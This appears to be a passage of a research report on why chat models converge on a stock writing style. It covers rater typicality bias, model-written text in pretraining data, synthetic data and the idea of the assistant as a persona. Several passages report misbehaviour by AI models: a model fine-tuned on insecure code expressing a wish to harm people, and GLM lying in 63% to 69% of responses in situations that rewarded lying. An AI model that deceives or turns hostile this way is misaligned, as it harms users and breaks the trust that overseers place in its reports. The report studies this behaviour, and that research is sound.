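One explanation for the style is the preferences of the people who rate answers. In their 2025 work on "verbalized sampling", Zhang and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the competing answers are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings does not remove this "typicality bias". A system that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

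A little algebra shows why such a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose an answer's rating is its quality Q plus a bonus of τ × log P_base, where P_base is the probability that the base model gave the answer. The developer trains for high ratings, with a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then:

P_new ∝ P_base^(1 + τ/λ) × exp(Q/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Without the bonus, τ is zero and equally good answers keep their original proportions. With it, the exponent rises above 1 and the most likely of these answers gets a larger share of the probability. For example, three equally good opening sentences might have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the bonus has twice the weight of the penalty, the exponent is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. With an exponent of 10, the first sentence gets over 99%.

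Pretraining and post-training can both contribute to the style, because post-training starts from the base model's probabilities. If chatbot prose in the pretraining data has made "delve into" slightly more likely than its alternatives at the start of an essay, post-training could make the phrase dominant even if raters have no opinion about it. If the base model had learned only from human text, the same process would favour the opening phrase most common in human writing.

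*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the remedy for this loss of variety that gave Zhang and colleagues' work its name. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee instead of one, each with its probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This recovers some of the lost variety without further training, which suggests that chat training changes what a model usually writes more than what it is able to write.

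Researchers disagree about which training stage narrows models' output. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference optimisation, for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the answers meant the same thing. That is not necessarily bad, since the questions are factual. Anand and colleagues, by contrast, generally found the strongest stylistic trace after supervised fine-tuning, though later stages contributed in some genres, such as news.

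These results may be compatible, because a model could learn the register from example answers and then come to repeat a few forms during preference optimisation. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that the largest loss of variety comes at different stages in different model families, and reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

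### The lighthouse keeper

Stories are the clearest case of a default that researchers have traced through the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI simply to write a story, using five near-identical wordings a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", and just over half contained "lighthouse".

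The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, so the researchers could look for the source. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Assistants' stories | Published novels | OLMo 3 pretraining fiction | OLMo 3 post-training fiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

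Pretraining looks like a poor explanation here. The words are rare in OLMo 3's pretraining fiction, and the names are much more common in the post-training stories. But only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference optimisation data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

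Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, both common in the other stories, and leaves the lighthouse keeper as the safest choice. They have not tested this. Part of the mismatch may also have a simpler explanation. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, which people presumably requested by naming the characters. Lighthouse stories could make up much more than 4% of replies to a bare "write a story", and that is the share a model would learn to match. The study also didn't try the prompt on the OLMo 3 base model, which would have been the most direct test.

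Model-written text can also enter through post-training. Most of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The name "Elara" hardly appears in published novels, so its high rate in the post-training stories probably comes from another model that used the name often. A style learned in post-training can therefore still come from an earlier model.

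### Raters' dialects, length and format

Raters also have their own ways of writing. Developers often hire them in lower-wage countries, and one popular theory is that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" came from Nigerian English. Chooi found a natural experiment to test the influence of Nigerian raters. Scale AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta probably used Scale's workers for both models, though this isn't confirmed.

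Chooi compared the frequencies of two-word sequences in the models' answers with those in collections of American and Nigerian English. The Jensen–Shannon distance, or JSD, between two sets of frequencies runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. For each model, Chooi calculated:

lean towards Nigerian English = JSD(model, American) − JSD(model, Nigerian)

The change from post-training is the chat version's lean minus the base model's. The two base models had a similar lean, but post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. The chat version of Llama 2 also used fewer contractions than its base model, which fits the formal register that Nigerian schools teach. Llama 3.1's chat version used more contractions than its base, which suggests that post-training doesn't always make models more formal.

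This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of model families. Meta changed other parts of its post-training between the two releases, and the American and Nigerian collections contain different kinds of writing, so a shift towards one could be a shift of genre. There is too little data on "delve" itself to draw a conclusion. It appeared in 7 word pairs in Llama 2's chat answers and 12 in Llama 3.1's, even though Llama 3.1 probably had no Nigerian raters.

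Length and layout may be the most direct influence. If raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, a model earns higher ratings by adding a preamble, an extra caveat and a closing summary. Adding headings also raises its ratings if they make the answer look more thorough. Anand and colleagues cite earlier research on length bias, including a study of the same bias in language models that act as raters, so replacing human raters with models would not necessarily solve the problem. Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply, may also play a part, since *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which they reduced variety.

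### The assistant before chat training

Post-training may also draw on something the base model already has. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to answer questions as 275 characters, from an editor to a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. They then subtracted the average activity for all the characters from the activity for the ordinary assistant. This gave a direction that runs from theatrical characters to the assistant, with consultants, analysts and reviewers near the assistant end.

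Gemma 2 27B already distinguishes characters in a similar way before chat training. When the researchers fed the chat version's answers to the base version, the main differences between characters were nearly identical in both. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both models were processing the same text, and any good language model should distinguish a pirate's writing from a consultant's.

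In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers used the direction from the chat versions to shift the internal activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and much less often described a religious purpose. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", traits such as friendly and kind became more common.

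Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant's character comes mainly from human characters in the pretraining text, and that associations such as being an AI come later. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, likewise describes the assistant as a mix of roles, such as teacher and consultant, that post-training then refines.

That would explain much of the stock style without contamination. Consultants' reports have headings and bullet points, coaches encourage people, and careful professionals qualify their advice. The completions fit this explanation fairly well, since a direction built mainly from chatbot transcripts might have produced more sentences about being a language model. But "My job is to" is also a typically human way to begin a sentence, and the experiment measured what kind of character was speaking without measuring how often it used headers or "delve".

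Both base models also date from 2024, so their training data could have contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing as well as writing by human professionals. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT, such as Pythia, would help separate the two influences. If the same direction also produced consultants in that model, chatbot text could not be the direction's original source.

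## How much model-written text goes into pretraining?

Nobody outside the companies concerned knows what share of the pretraining text for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini came from earlier models. But researchers have sampled the open web, which supplies much of the pretraining text, and their samples help to estimate how much model-written text gets in by accident. Some developers of open models also publish what went into their training data, including how much model-written text they added deliberately.

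### Model-written text on the open web

Most estimates start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with a detector called Open Pangram, and counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI writing or editing. In July 2026, 10% of all pages met this threshold, as did 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

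The 35% figure covers only pages with a date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of the total according to Pew Research Center's methodology. A rough calculation suggests that AI text may be more common on these pages, which probably include many news stories and blog posts, than on undated ones. Open Pangram flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when the true share was close to zero. If it flagged 35% of all newer pages and 1% of older ones, an overall rate of 10% would mean that only about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot are newer, which seems low.

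*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found the same number using a different archive. The researchers sampled pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by date of first capture, from August 2022 to May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each English page if it had at least 100 words. The commercial detector Pangram v3 classified roughly 35% of the newest websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In the researchers' own tests, the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But they used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths, and a detector with a true error rate above 10% could still classify 20 texts in a row correctly.

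The two studies' results match partly by coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues measured pages that were new in 2025, while the Pew figure is an average over all pages dated since November 2022, including those from 2023, when AI text was rarer. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, so their results may share the same errors.

The marketing agency Graphite estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new English articles since early 2025 were primarily AI-generated. It used three detectors from different companies, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, less than 2% of articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had edited. Its estimate is probably higher than the others because it covers only articles and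 listicles, which companies publish in large numbers to attract search traffic.

The largest sample comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, who analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The simplest version of such a correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

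Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of them presumably by mistake, and caught about 72.5% of fully model-written English text in benchmark tests. If it flags 25% of English-only pages today, the corrected share of model-written pages is (0.25 − 0.045) ÷ (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model in which the error rates vary with the type of page. They added a second detector, Binoculars, but it did little better than chance on web pages, so their correction depends mostly on Open Pangram.

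| Study | Pages counted | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | About 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | About 24% |
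| Visokay and colleagues | English only, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 33% |

Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% are surprisingly far apart, since both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl, a month apart. Correcting for missed text explains little of the gap, because the formula above raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The gap more likely comes from how the teams prepared the text. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of captures. The Pew researchers used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which usually keep the menus, and these could make the detector miss an AI-written passage. Nobody has tested this explanation. The higher figure is probably more relevant to training, because developers also tend to strip menus and discard very short pages.

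Graphite reports that the model-written share of new articles has levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues find that the model-written share of the whole web is rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Both can be true, because if models write half of all new articles, each month's articles still raise the model-written share of a web that is mostly older, human text.

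These shares don't directly measure how much of the web is in the stock assistant style, but the Pew researchers also counted some of the style's markers in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and contrasts such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. A set of words that models favour, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, though nearly all of that increase had happened by early 2024. These counts don't depend on a detector, but they can't separate model-written text from text by people who have picked up the same habits.

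### From web pages to training tokens

Even if models wrote a third of new pages, model-written text could make up a much smaller share of the training tokens or, in some circumstances, a larger one. Developers usually combine many years of snapshots, so most of the text may predate ChatGPT. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month, but many of these are new copies of old pages.

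Removing duplicate pages, called deduplication, can increase the share of model-written text because it tends to remove more old text than new. A page from 2012 has had many more chances to be captured twice than a page from last month. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text for training, still contains 80% duplicates.

Developers also discard most pages that look like poor training material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined an extreme case, the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of pages filled with random nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze, and one of them ended up in FineWeb, a large public training collection. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed. The language filter had rated the page in FineWeb 98.5% likely to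 be English, even though the page contained the claim that the Red Sox were "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Fluent assistant prose should pass such filters far more easily, though whether it outperforms ordinary human prose depends on the filter.

The remaining sources don't all count equally, because developers train a model on some of them several times. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a synthetic mathematics dataset of 190.6 billion tokens. The model trained on it five times, so the dataset counted as 953 billion tokens, or 4.1% of the training total.

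A worked example shows how much these steps matter. Suppose that a developer starts with 100 trillion tokens of web text, of which 80 trillion predate ChatGPT, and that models wrote 35% of the remaining 20 trillion. The developer then does three things:

- Deduplication leaves a quarter of the older text and half of the newer text.
- A quality filter keeps one token in five, whoever wrote it.
- The developer adds 3 trillion tokens of human-written books, papers and code, and uses them twice.

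| Trillions of tokens | Older web text | Newer human web text | Model-written web text | Other sources | Model-written share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw snapshots | 80 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 7% |
| After deduplication | 20 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 12% |
| After filtering | 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 12% |
| Final mixture | 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 6% |

The 35% comes from a measurement that counted every AI-edited page as fully model-written, and the other numbers are illustrative. If the filter kept model-written text at twice the rate of human text, the final share would be 11%, and at half the rate it would be 3%. The share would also depend on which websites were included. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites and about 6% on American university and government domains.

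### Text that developers generate on purpose

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tests the three main ways developers produce synthetic text for pretraining. The simplest is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page. Kang and colleagues asked for clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia. A rambling blog post about sourdough might become a tidy entry with a definition, a list of ingredients and an explanation of fermentation. The facts still come from a person, but the model chooses the wording and layout, which are the features this report is about.

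Question-and-answer conversion turns the same kind of page into a conversation. The sourdough post might become a series of questions and answers about how long the dough should rest and what to do if it doesn't rise. The result resembles a chat with an assistant, so it matters most for the narrower version of claim 3, about pages that look like chatbot conversations.

The model also supplies the content in generated textbooks, a popular approach since Microsoft's early Phi models. Kang and colleagues gave the model random keywords from Common Crawl and asked for chapters with definitions, worked examples and often exercises. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens.

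Kang and colleagues generated all their synthetic text with one small chat model, a post-trained version of Mistral 7B. A chat model can be expected to carry its own register into whatever it rewrites. A base model would probably introduce less of the assistant style, but it is also worse at following rewriting instructions.

Rewriting can also multiply text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens, while web documents in the source collection averaged 1,243. Two rewrites of an average page would therefore contain more tokens than the original. Translation can too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using a model to translate whole English documents into twelve Indian languages for training.

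### How much developers disclose

One of the clearest disclosures concerns Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI with 400 billion parameters. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, from which the model saw a proportional sample of 17 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it:

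- About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, including question-and-answer conversion.
- About 1 trillion were multilingual.
- About 0.8 trillion were code.

If all of this text went into the mixture once, it made up about 40% of the total, nearly seven times the share of accidental contamination in the worked example. Even if the accidental share were three times as high as in that example, Trinity Large would have trained on more model-written text that its developers commissioned than they collected by accident.

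Other reports are harder to interpret. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) says that NVIDIA trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. A single category of filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or about 46% overall (a little over 9 trillion tokens). This category combines human pages with model-written versions of them, so synthetic web text must account for less than 46% of the training data. But the data also included other synthetic material, such as legal questions and multiple-choice tests, so the total synthetic share could be higher than the synthetic web share.

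Published shares also describe the data mix a developer planned. The Nemotron 3.5 report notes that its percentages are sampling settings, not counts of the tokens the model was trained on. The difference is probably small for large, well-mixed sources, but it is another reason not to treat such percentages as exact.

Developers differ in how much synthetic text they use. For the model Steerling-8B, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared real web pages, question-and-answer versions of the same pages, and a mixture of the two. Average test scores were almost identical, and the developers chose the real pages. By contrast, *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open, entirely synthetic pretraining collection, though the models trained on it are mostly small.

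Text generated for one model can also spread to others. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from NVIDIA's published collections, which include both human and synthetic text. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes using one of these collections, which NVIDIA had produced with the help of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Text from those models therefore reached EngGPT2 through NVIDIA's dataset rather than through a web crawl.

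For closed models, the public gets much less detail. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the summary has a section on synthetic data, which covers whether the developer used any, whether it was text or something else, and which models generated it. A developer could complete this section without revealing what share of its training tokens was synthetic. Large companies have the same reasons as Arcee and NVIDIA to generate training text, and more computing power, but that doesn't show how much they use.

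### Instruction data in base models

Some synthetic pretraining text consists of the kind of example answers developers use for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). NVIDIA calls this "SFT-style" data. Its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divided such data into general, scientific and coding sets, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining later included all three. The German–English model mentioned above was trained for five passes over its mathematics set and six over one of its general sets.

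Developers often put this material near the end of pretraining. Nemotron 3 Ultra's data favoured variety for the first 15 trillion tokens and quality for the last 5 trillion. Over those last 5 trillion, NVIDIA steadily reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. A final phase of 33 billion tokens, meant to teach the model to handle very long documents, added more SFT-style data. NVIDIA then released the result as a base model.

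One reason to include exam-style questions in pretraining is that they raise a base model's scores on exam-style tests. When NVIDIA added synthetic questions and answers to a 100-billion-token training run, the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Developers compare their base models on such tests, so they have an incentive to include the data even though post-training will cover similar material later.

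SYNTH takes this furthest by merging pretraining and post-training into a single stage. *It's All Training* reports that a 600-million-parameter model pretrained only on web data gave no valid answers until it was post-trained. The SYNTH models learn to answer questions during pretraining, so they have no separate base model to compare with the assistant.

Model-written text in pretraining makes comparisons between base models and assistants harder to interpret. If a recent base model writes like ChatGPT, the cause could be the web, rephrased pages, or a few hundred billion tokens of example answers near the end of training. If the base model and the assistant are similar, that might only mean that some of the assistant's training happened early. A fairer comparison would use a copy of the model saved before the developer added any instruction data. That copy might still have learned from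 question-and-answer versions of web pages, so those would have to be left out too.

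## How could model-written text change what a model writes by default?

Figures such as Trinity Large's 40% include all model-written tokens, whether they come from a rewritten blog post or a reply to a chatbot user. The style of a model trained on that mixture depends on what usually followed similar openings in the training data, so the model does not simply write like an assistant 40% of the time.

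### How context changes the share

Suppose that models wrote a share m of all the training passages. Passages of a certain kind make up a fraction a of the model-written text and a fraction h of the human text. The model-written share of that kind of passage is then:

m × a ÷ (m × a + (1 − m) × h)

Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 passages, and questions followed by structured answers make up 20% of the model-written passages but only 1% of the human-written ones. That gives 20 such passages by models and 9 by people, so models wrote 69% of them.

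Now suppose that the prompt is the opening of a village newsletter's report on a flower show, and that such openings are 50 times likelier in human text. Before the model sees the opening, the odds that another model wrote the passage are 1 to 9. The opening changes them to 1 to 450, or about 0.2%. The same calculation for other overall shares gives:

| Model-written share of all passages | Share of question-and-answer passages | Share of passages with the newsletter opening |
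| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.8% |

The share of text in the stock style differs from the share written by models, because people also write structured answers and models can write in other styles. If 90% of the model-written answers and 10% of the human ones were in the stock style, about 65% of the answers to such questions would be in that style (0.69 × 90% + 0.31 × 10%). Post-training could then raise the 69% to about 92% if it cubed the base model's probabilities, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, and raters liked model-written and human answers equally.

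Many prompts fall between these extremes, and what the model writes first can determine the rest. Suppose the odds that the text is model-written start at 1 to 9, and the model writes a heading, a bold term and a short list. If each is three times as likely in model-written text as in other text, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75%. Headings and lists tend to occur together, so the real rise would be smaller, but a slight tendency at the start of a page could still grow into a full assistant-style answer.

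A network only approximates the frequencies in its training text, so these calculations show what an ideal predictor would do. But real models do depend heavily on context, even after post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Claude continued the text as though the request were a line in a data file, adding brackets and software version numbers instead of writing a poem.

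The separation between contexts isn't complete. In another of their tests, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it gets, but the message breaks off before the result. One task is a probability question and the other is a request for help poisoning a city's water. When Claude continued the user's message, the coin landed on the probability question 88% of the time and on the poisoning task 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Training on the assistant's side of conversations had changed what the model wrote on the user's side.

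An informal experiment shows what the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 associates with chatbots. The prompt introduced a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which existed when DeepSeek collected the training data. The experimenter generated 50 continuations for each name. Many were incoherent, but others sounded like the stock assistant, with a numbered explanation of how a pendulum works, praise for a vague plan, and a statement that an AI language model has no feelings. In one conversation, set in 2017, GPT-5 gave curt answers and said it was conscious. The base model had evidently learned the stock assistant as one of several possible chatbots. The experimenter chose the examples by hand, so they don't show how often the stock assistant appears.

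*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of context, although it concerns values rather than style. The researchers used a Gemini model to write two sets of documents about compassion for animals, with 5,400 rows in each. Only one set described AI assistants as typically showing this compassion. The researchers then trained a copy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on each set, using the same procedure. The model trained on the documents about compassionate assistants became noticeably more compassionate than the other.

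### The assistant as a character

Word frequencies alone don't explain why the features of the stock style tend to arrive together. One explanation is that a model learns what kinds of people and machines produce text, and uses that knowledge to predict what comes next. Marks and colleagues call their version of this idea the persona selection model. It makes two claims:

- During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.
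- Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is older than its name. The essay *Janus' Simulators*, for example, describes ChatGPT as a system that can only simulate and that training has confined to one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The persona selection model predicts that a training example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it. This would explain why training a model in a narrow habit can also give it other traits of a plausible author. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

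Training on descriptions of a character can have a similar effect. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. By the same mechanism, a model could learn some of the stock style from human-written articles that complain about it, such as an essay on ChatGPT's frequent use of em dashes.

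An earlier argument about the same character, nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025), starts from the fact that the first developers of chat assistants asked base models to imitate something that did not yet exist. The training text contained fictional robots and helpful people, but no transcripts of a real general-purpose AI assistant. According to Jan's summary in *Jan's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that short instructions and post-training left most of the character undefined, and that each new model filled in more of it from text about earlier assistants.

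The two accounts have slightly different implications now that the web is full of text from real assistants. If post-training selects a character, that text provides a ready-made candidate whose voice, layout and manners come as a set, so a developer who rewards only helpful answers might also get the headings and the closing summary. If the character was mostly undefined, details that nobody chose can become part of it because the first widely used assistant happened to have them. Marks and colleagues also allow for this, suggesting that text about earlier chatbots may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that later ones reuse.

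Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis suggests that a model's default character could still draw much from human characters. Marks and colleagues point out that Claude has used phrases such as "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A character based only on chatbot transcripts would presumably refer to itself as human less often, although the transcripts contain such slips too.

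### Would post-training swamp the inherited character?

Jan's main objection to nostalgebraist is that reinforcement learning makes up much more of training than it used to, and that it creates new mechanisms inside the model instead of just selecting among old characters. nostalgebraist asked for evidence in reply. Training on ordinary documents that describe an assistant changes how the assistant behaves, and the insecure-code experiments changed the whole character rather than one habit.

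Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made an objection like Jan's but more quantitative. In a reply to nostalgebraist, he imagined a model with only a good and a bad character. Extra text about misbehaving AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds, but post-training would shift it much further in the direction the developer chose. If the bad character started with a probability of 1%, two bits would raise it to about 4%, and twenty bits in the other direction would then reduce it to about one in 26 million.

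This is a good argument about behaviour that post-training discourages, but it applies to style only if post-training also discourages the stock style. Developers penalise threats, whereas many raters like tidy headings and a confident summary. If post-training rewards two openings equally, it won't override the one the model learned to favour in pretraining, and if raters prefer the stock opening, both stages of training reinforce it.

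Janus, the researcher who described mode collapse in 2022, replied that earlier models' output influences new models more than any particular discussion of AI does. Janus thinks that post-training can turn this influence into something other than simple imitation, but that erasing it is much harder. Neither reply reported an experiment that would settle the question.

### Training on Claude's answers makes some models call themselves Claude

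If models associate a way of writing with a particular speaker, teaching a model that style should also change how it answers questions about its identity. To test this, researchers took 1,000 everyday questions from a public collection with human-written answers and collected new answers from several chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed examples that mentioned AI or named a model or developer, fine-tuned open models on each chat model's answers, and asked the fine-tuned models 22 questions about their identity, eight times each.

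One of the students was OLMo-3-32B, a base model. Before fine-tuning, it called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. These are the main results afterwards:

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Identity measured | Rate after fine-tuning | Rate after fine-tuning on human answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT | 70.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 54.0% | 2.8% |

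Training on the human answers, which contained no ChatGPT text, still raised the rate at which OLMo claimed to be GPT from 25.6% to 45.5%. Part of the rise came from OLMo naming a model more often, but GPT's share of the names also grew, from 51% to 73%. Learning to answer questions in a chat format may have been enough to make OLMo act more like the best-known chatbot. A developer could therefore pay people to write every example answer and still get a character partly based on ChatGPT.

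The researchers also looked for the source of the association. OLMo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on OLMo's identity. Across nine base models, the effects tended to be larger when the training data was more recent. GPT-4o's answers made every model except Pythia, whose data predates ChatGPT, significantly more likely to call itself GPT. Answers from the much newer GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo, perhaps because they sound less like the ChatGPT text in its pretraining data.

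The researchers had a model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in caveman English without Markdown, to separate the answers' style from their content. They tested the rewritten answers on three chat models that the original answers had strongly affected. In two of them, nearly all the effect disappeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the answers' content also affected that model.

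A model trained on Claude's answers may adopt Claude's identity only superficially. The chat version of Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But the Claude-trained model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, while Claude hedged every time. The researchers ran each training setup only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

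Style alone led two of the chat models to name a particular speaker, so they had already learned to link that speaker with a way of writing. For the argument about the stock style, this link matters more than which speaker they named. Fine-tuning on a thousand answers could strengthen the link but probably didn't create it, because the answers never named the speaker.

### Does the name bring back the style?

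The link might also work in the other direction, so that telling a model it is Claude makes it write like Claude. In July 2026, another team tested this on seven models, including GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, two Chinese models that users had caught calling themselves Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot trained on millions of exchanges with Claude. The team compared each model's behaviour with and without one added line in its instructions that gave it an identity.

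In situations that rewarded lying, the researchers counted a few markers of style. The numbers are percentages of responses that contained each marker:

| Marker | Real Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM, no identity | GLM told it is Claude | Kimi, no identity | Kimi told it is Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 12 | 42 | 11 | 11 |
| "Genuinely" | 92 | 28 | 69 | 56 | 48 |
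| "I appreciate" | 1 | 11 | 61 | 21 | 23 |
| Em dash | 0 | 54 | 93 | 95 | 92 |

GLM's writing changed a great deal when it was supposed to be Claude, but it used some markers of Claude's style far more often than Claude did. It used "I appreciate" in 61% of its responses, compared with 1% for the real Claude, and it used em dashes where Claude used none. GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of Claude, which could come from older Claude models or from people's descriptions of them. The researchers picked the markers by hand and counted them only in these unusual situations, so the table is weak evidence of how either model usually writes.

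GLM's behaviour also changed when it was told it was Claude, but the name wasn't the main reason. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of its responses without any instructions, and in 22% as Claude. Telling it that it was ChatGPT, GLM or just a helpful assistant had a similar effect, with rates between 20% and 40%. Instructions containing only the date reduced lying to 43%. Even a slight hint of normal use seems to have moved GLM towards the ordinary assistant.

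Kimi, by contrast, lied in at most 1% of responses whatever its name, and its style hardly changed. On 17 July it called itself Claude in 4 of 10 conversations without being told to, but three days later in none of 40, so Moonshot may have corrected this. The researchers suggest that any Claude text in Kimi's training had blended into its only assistant character. If so, the blend did not preserve Claude's voice very well, since Kimi used Claude's characteristic "with you" phrases about an eighth as often as Claude did.

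The difference between GLM and Kimi matters for what a model writes by default. If a style belongs to a separate character, a prompt can invoke or avoid it, as Gwern argued, but no single name or instruction can switch off a style that has merged into the assistant that answers every request. We can't tell from one test of two models which outcome is more common, and neither developer has published enough about its training data to explain the difference.

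### Traits that survive filtering

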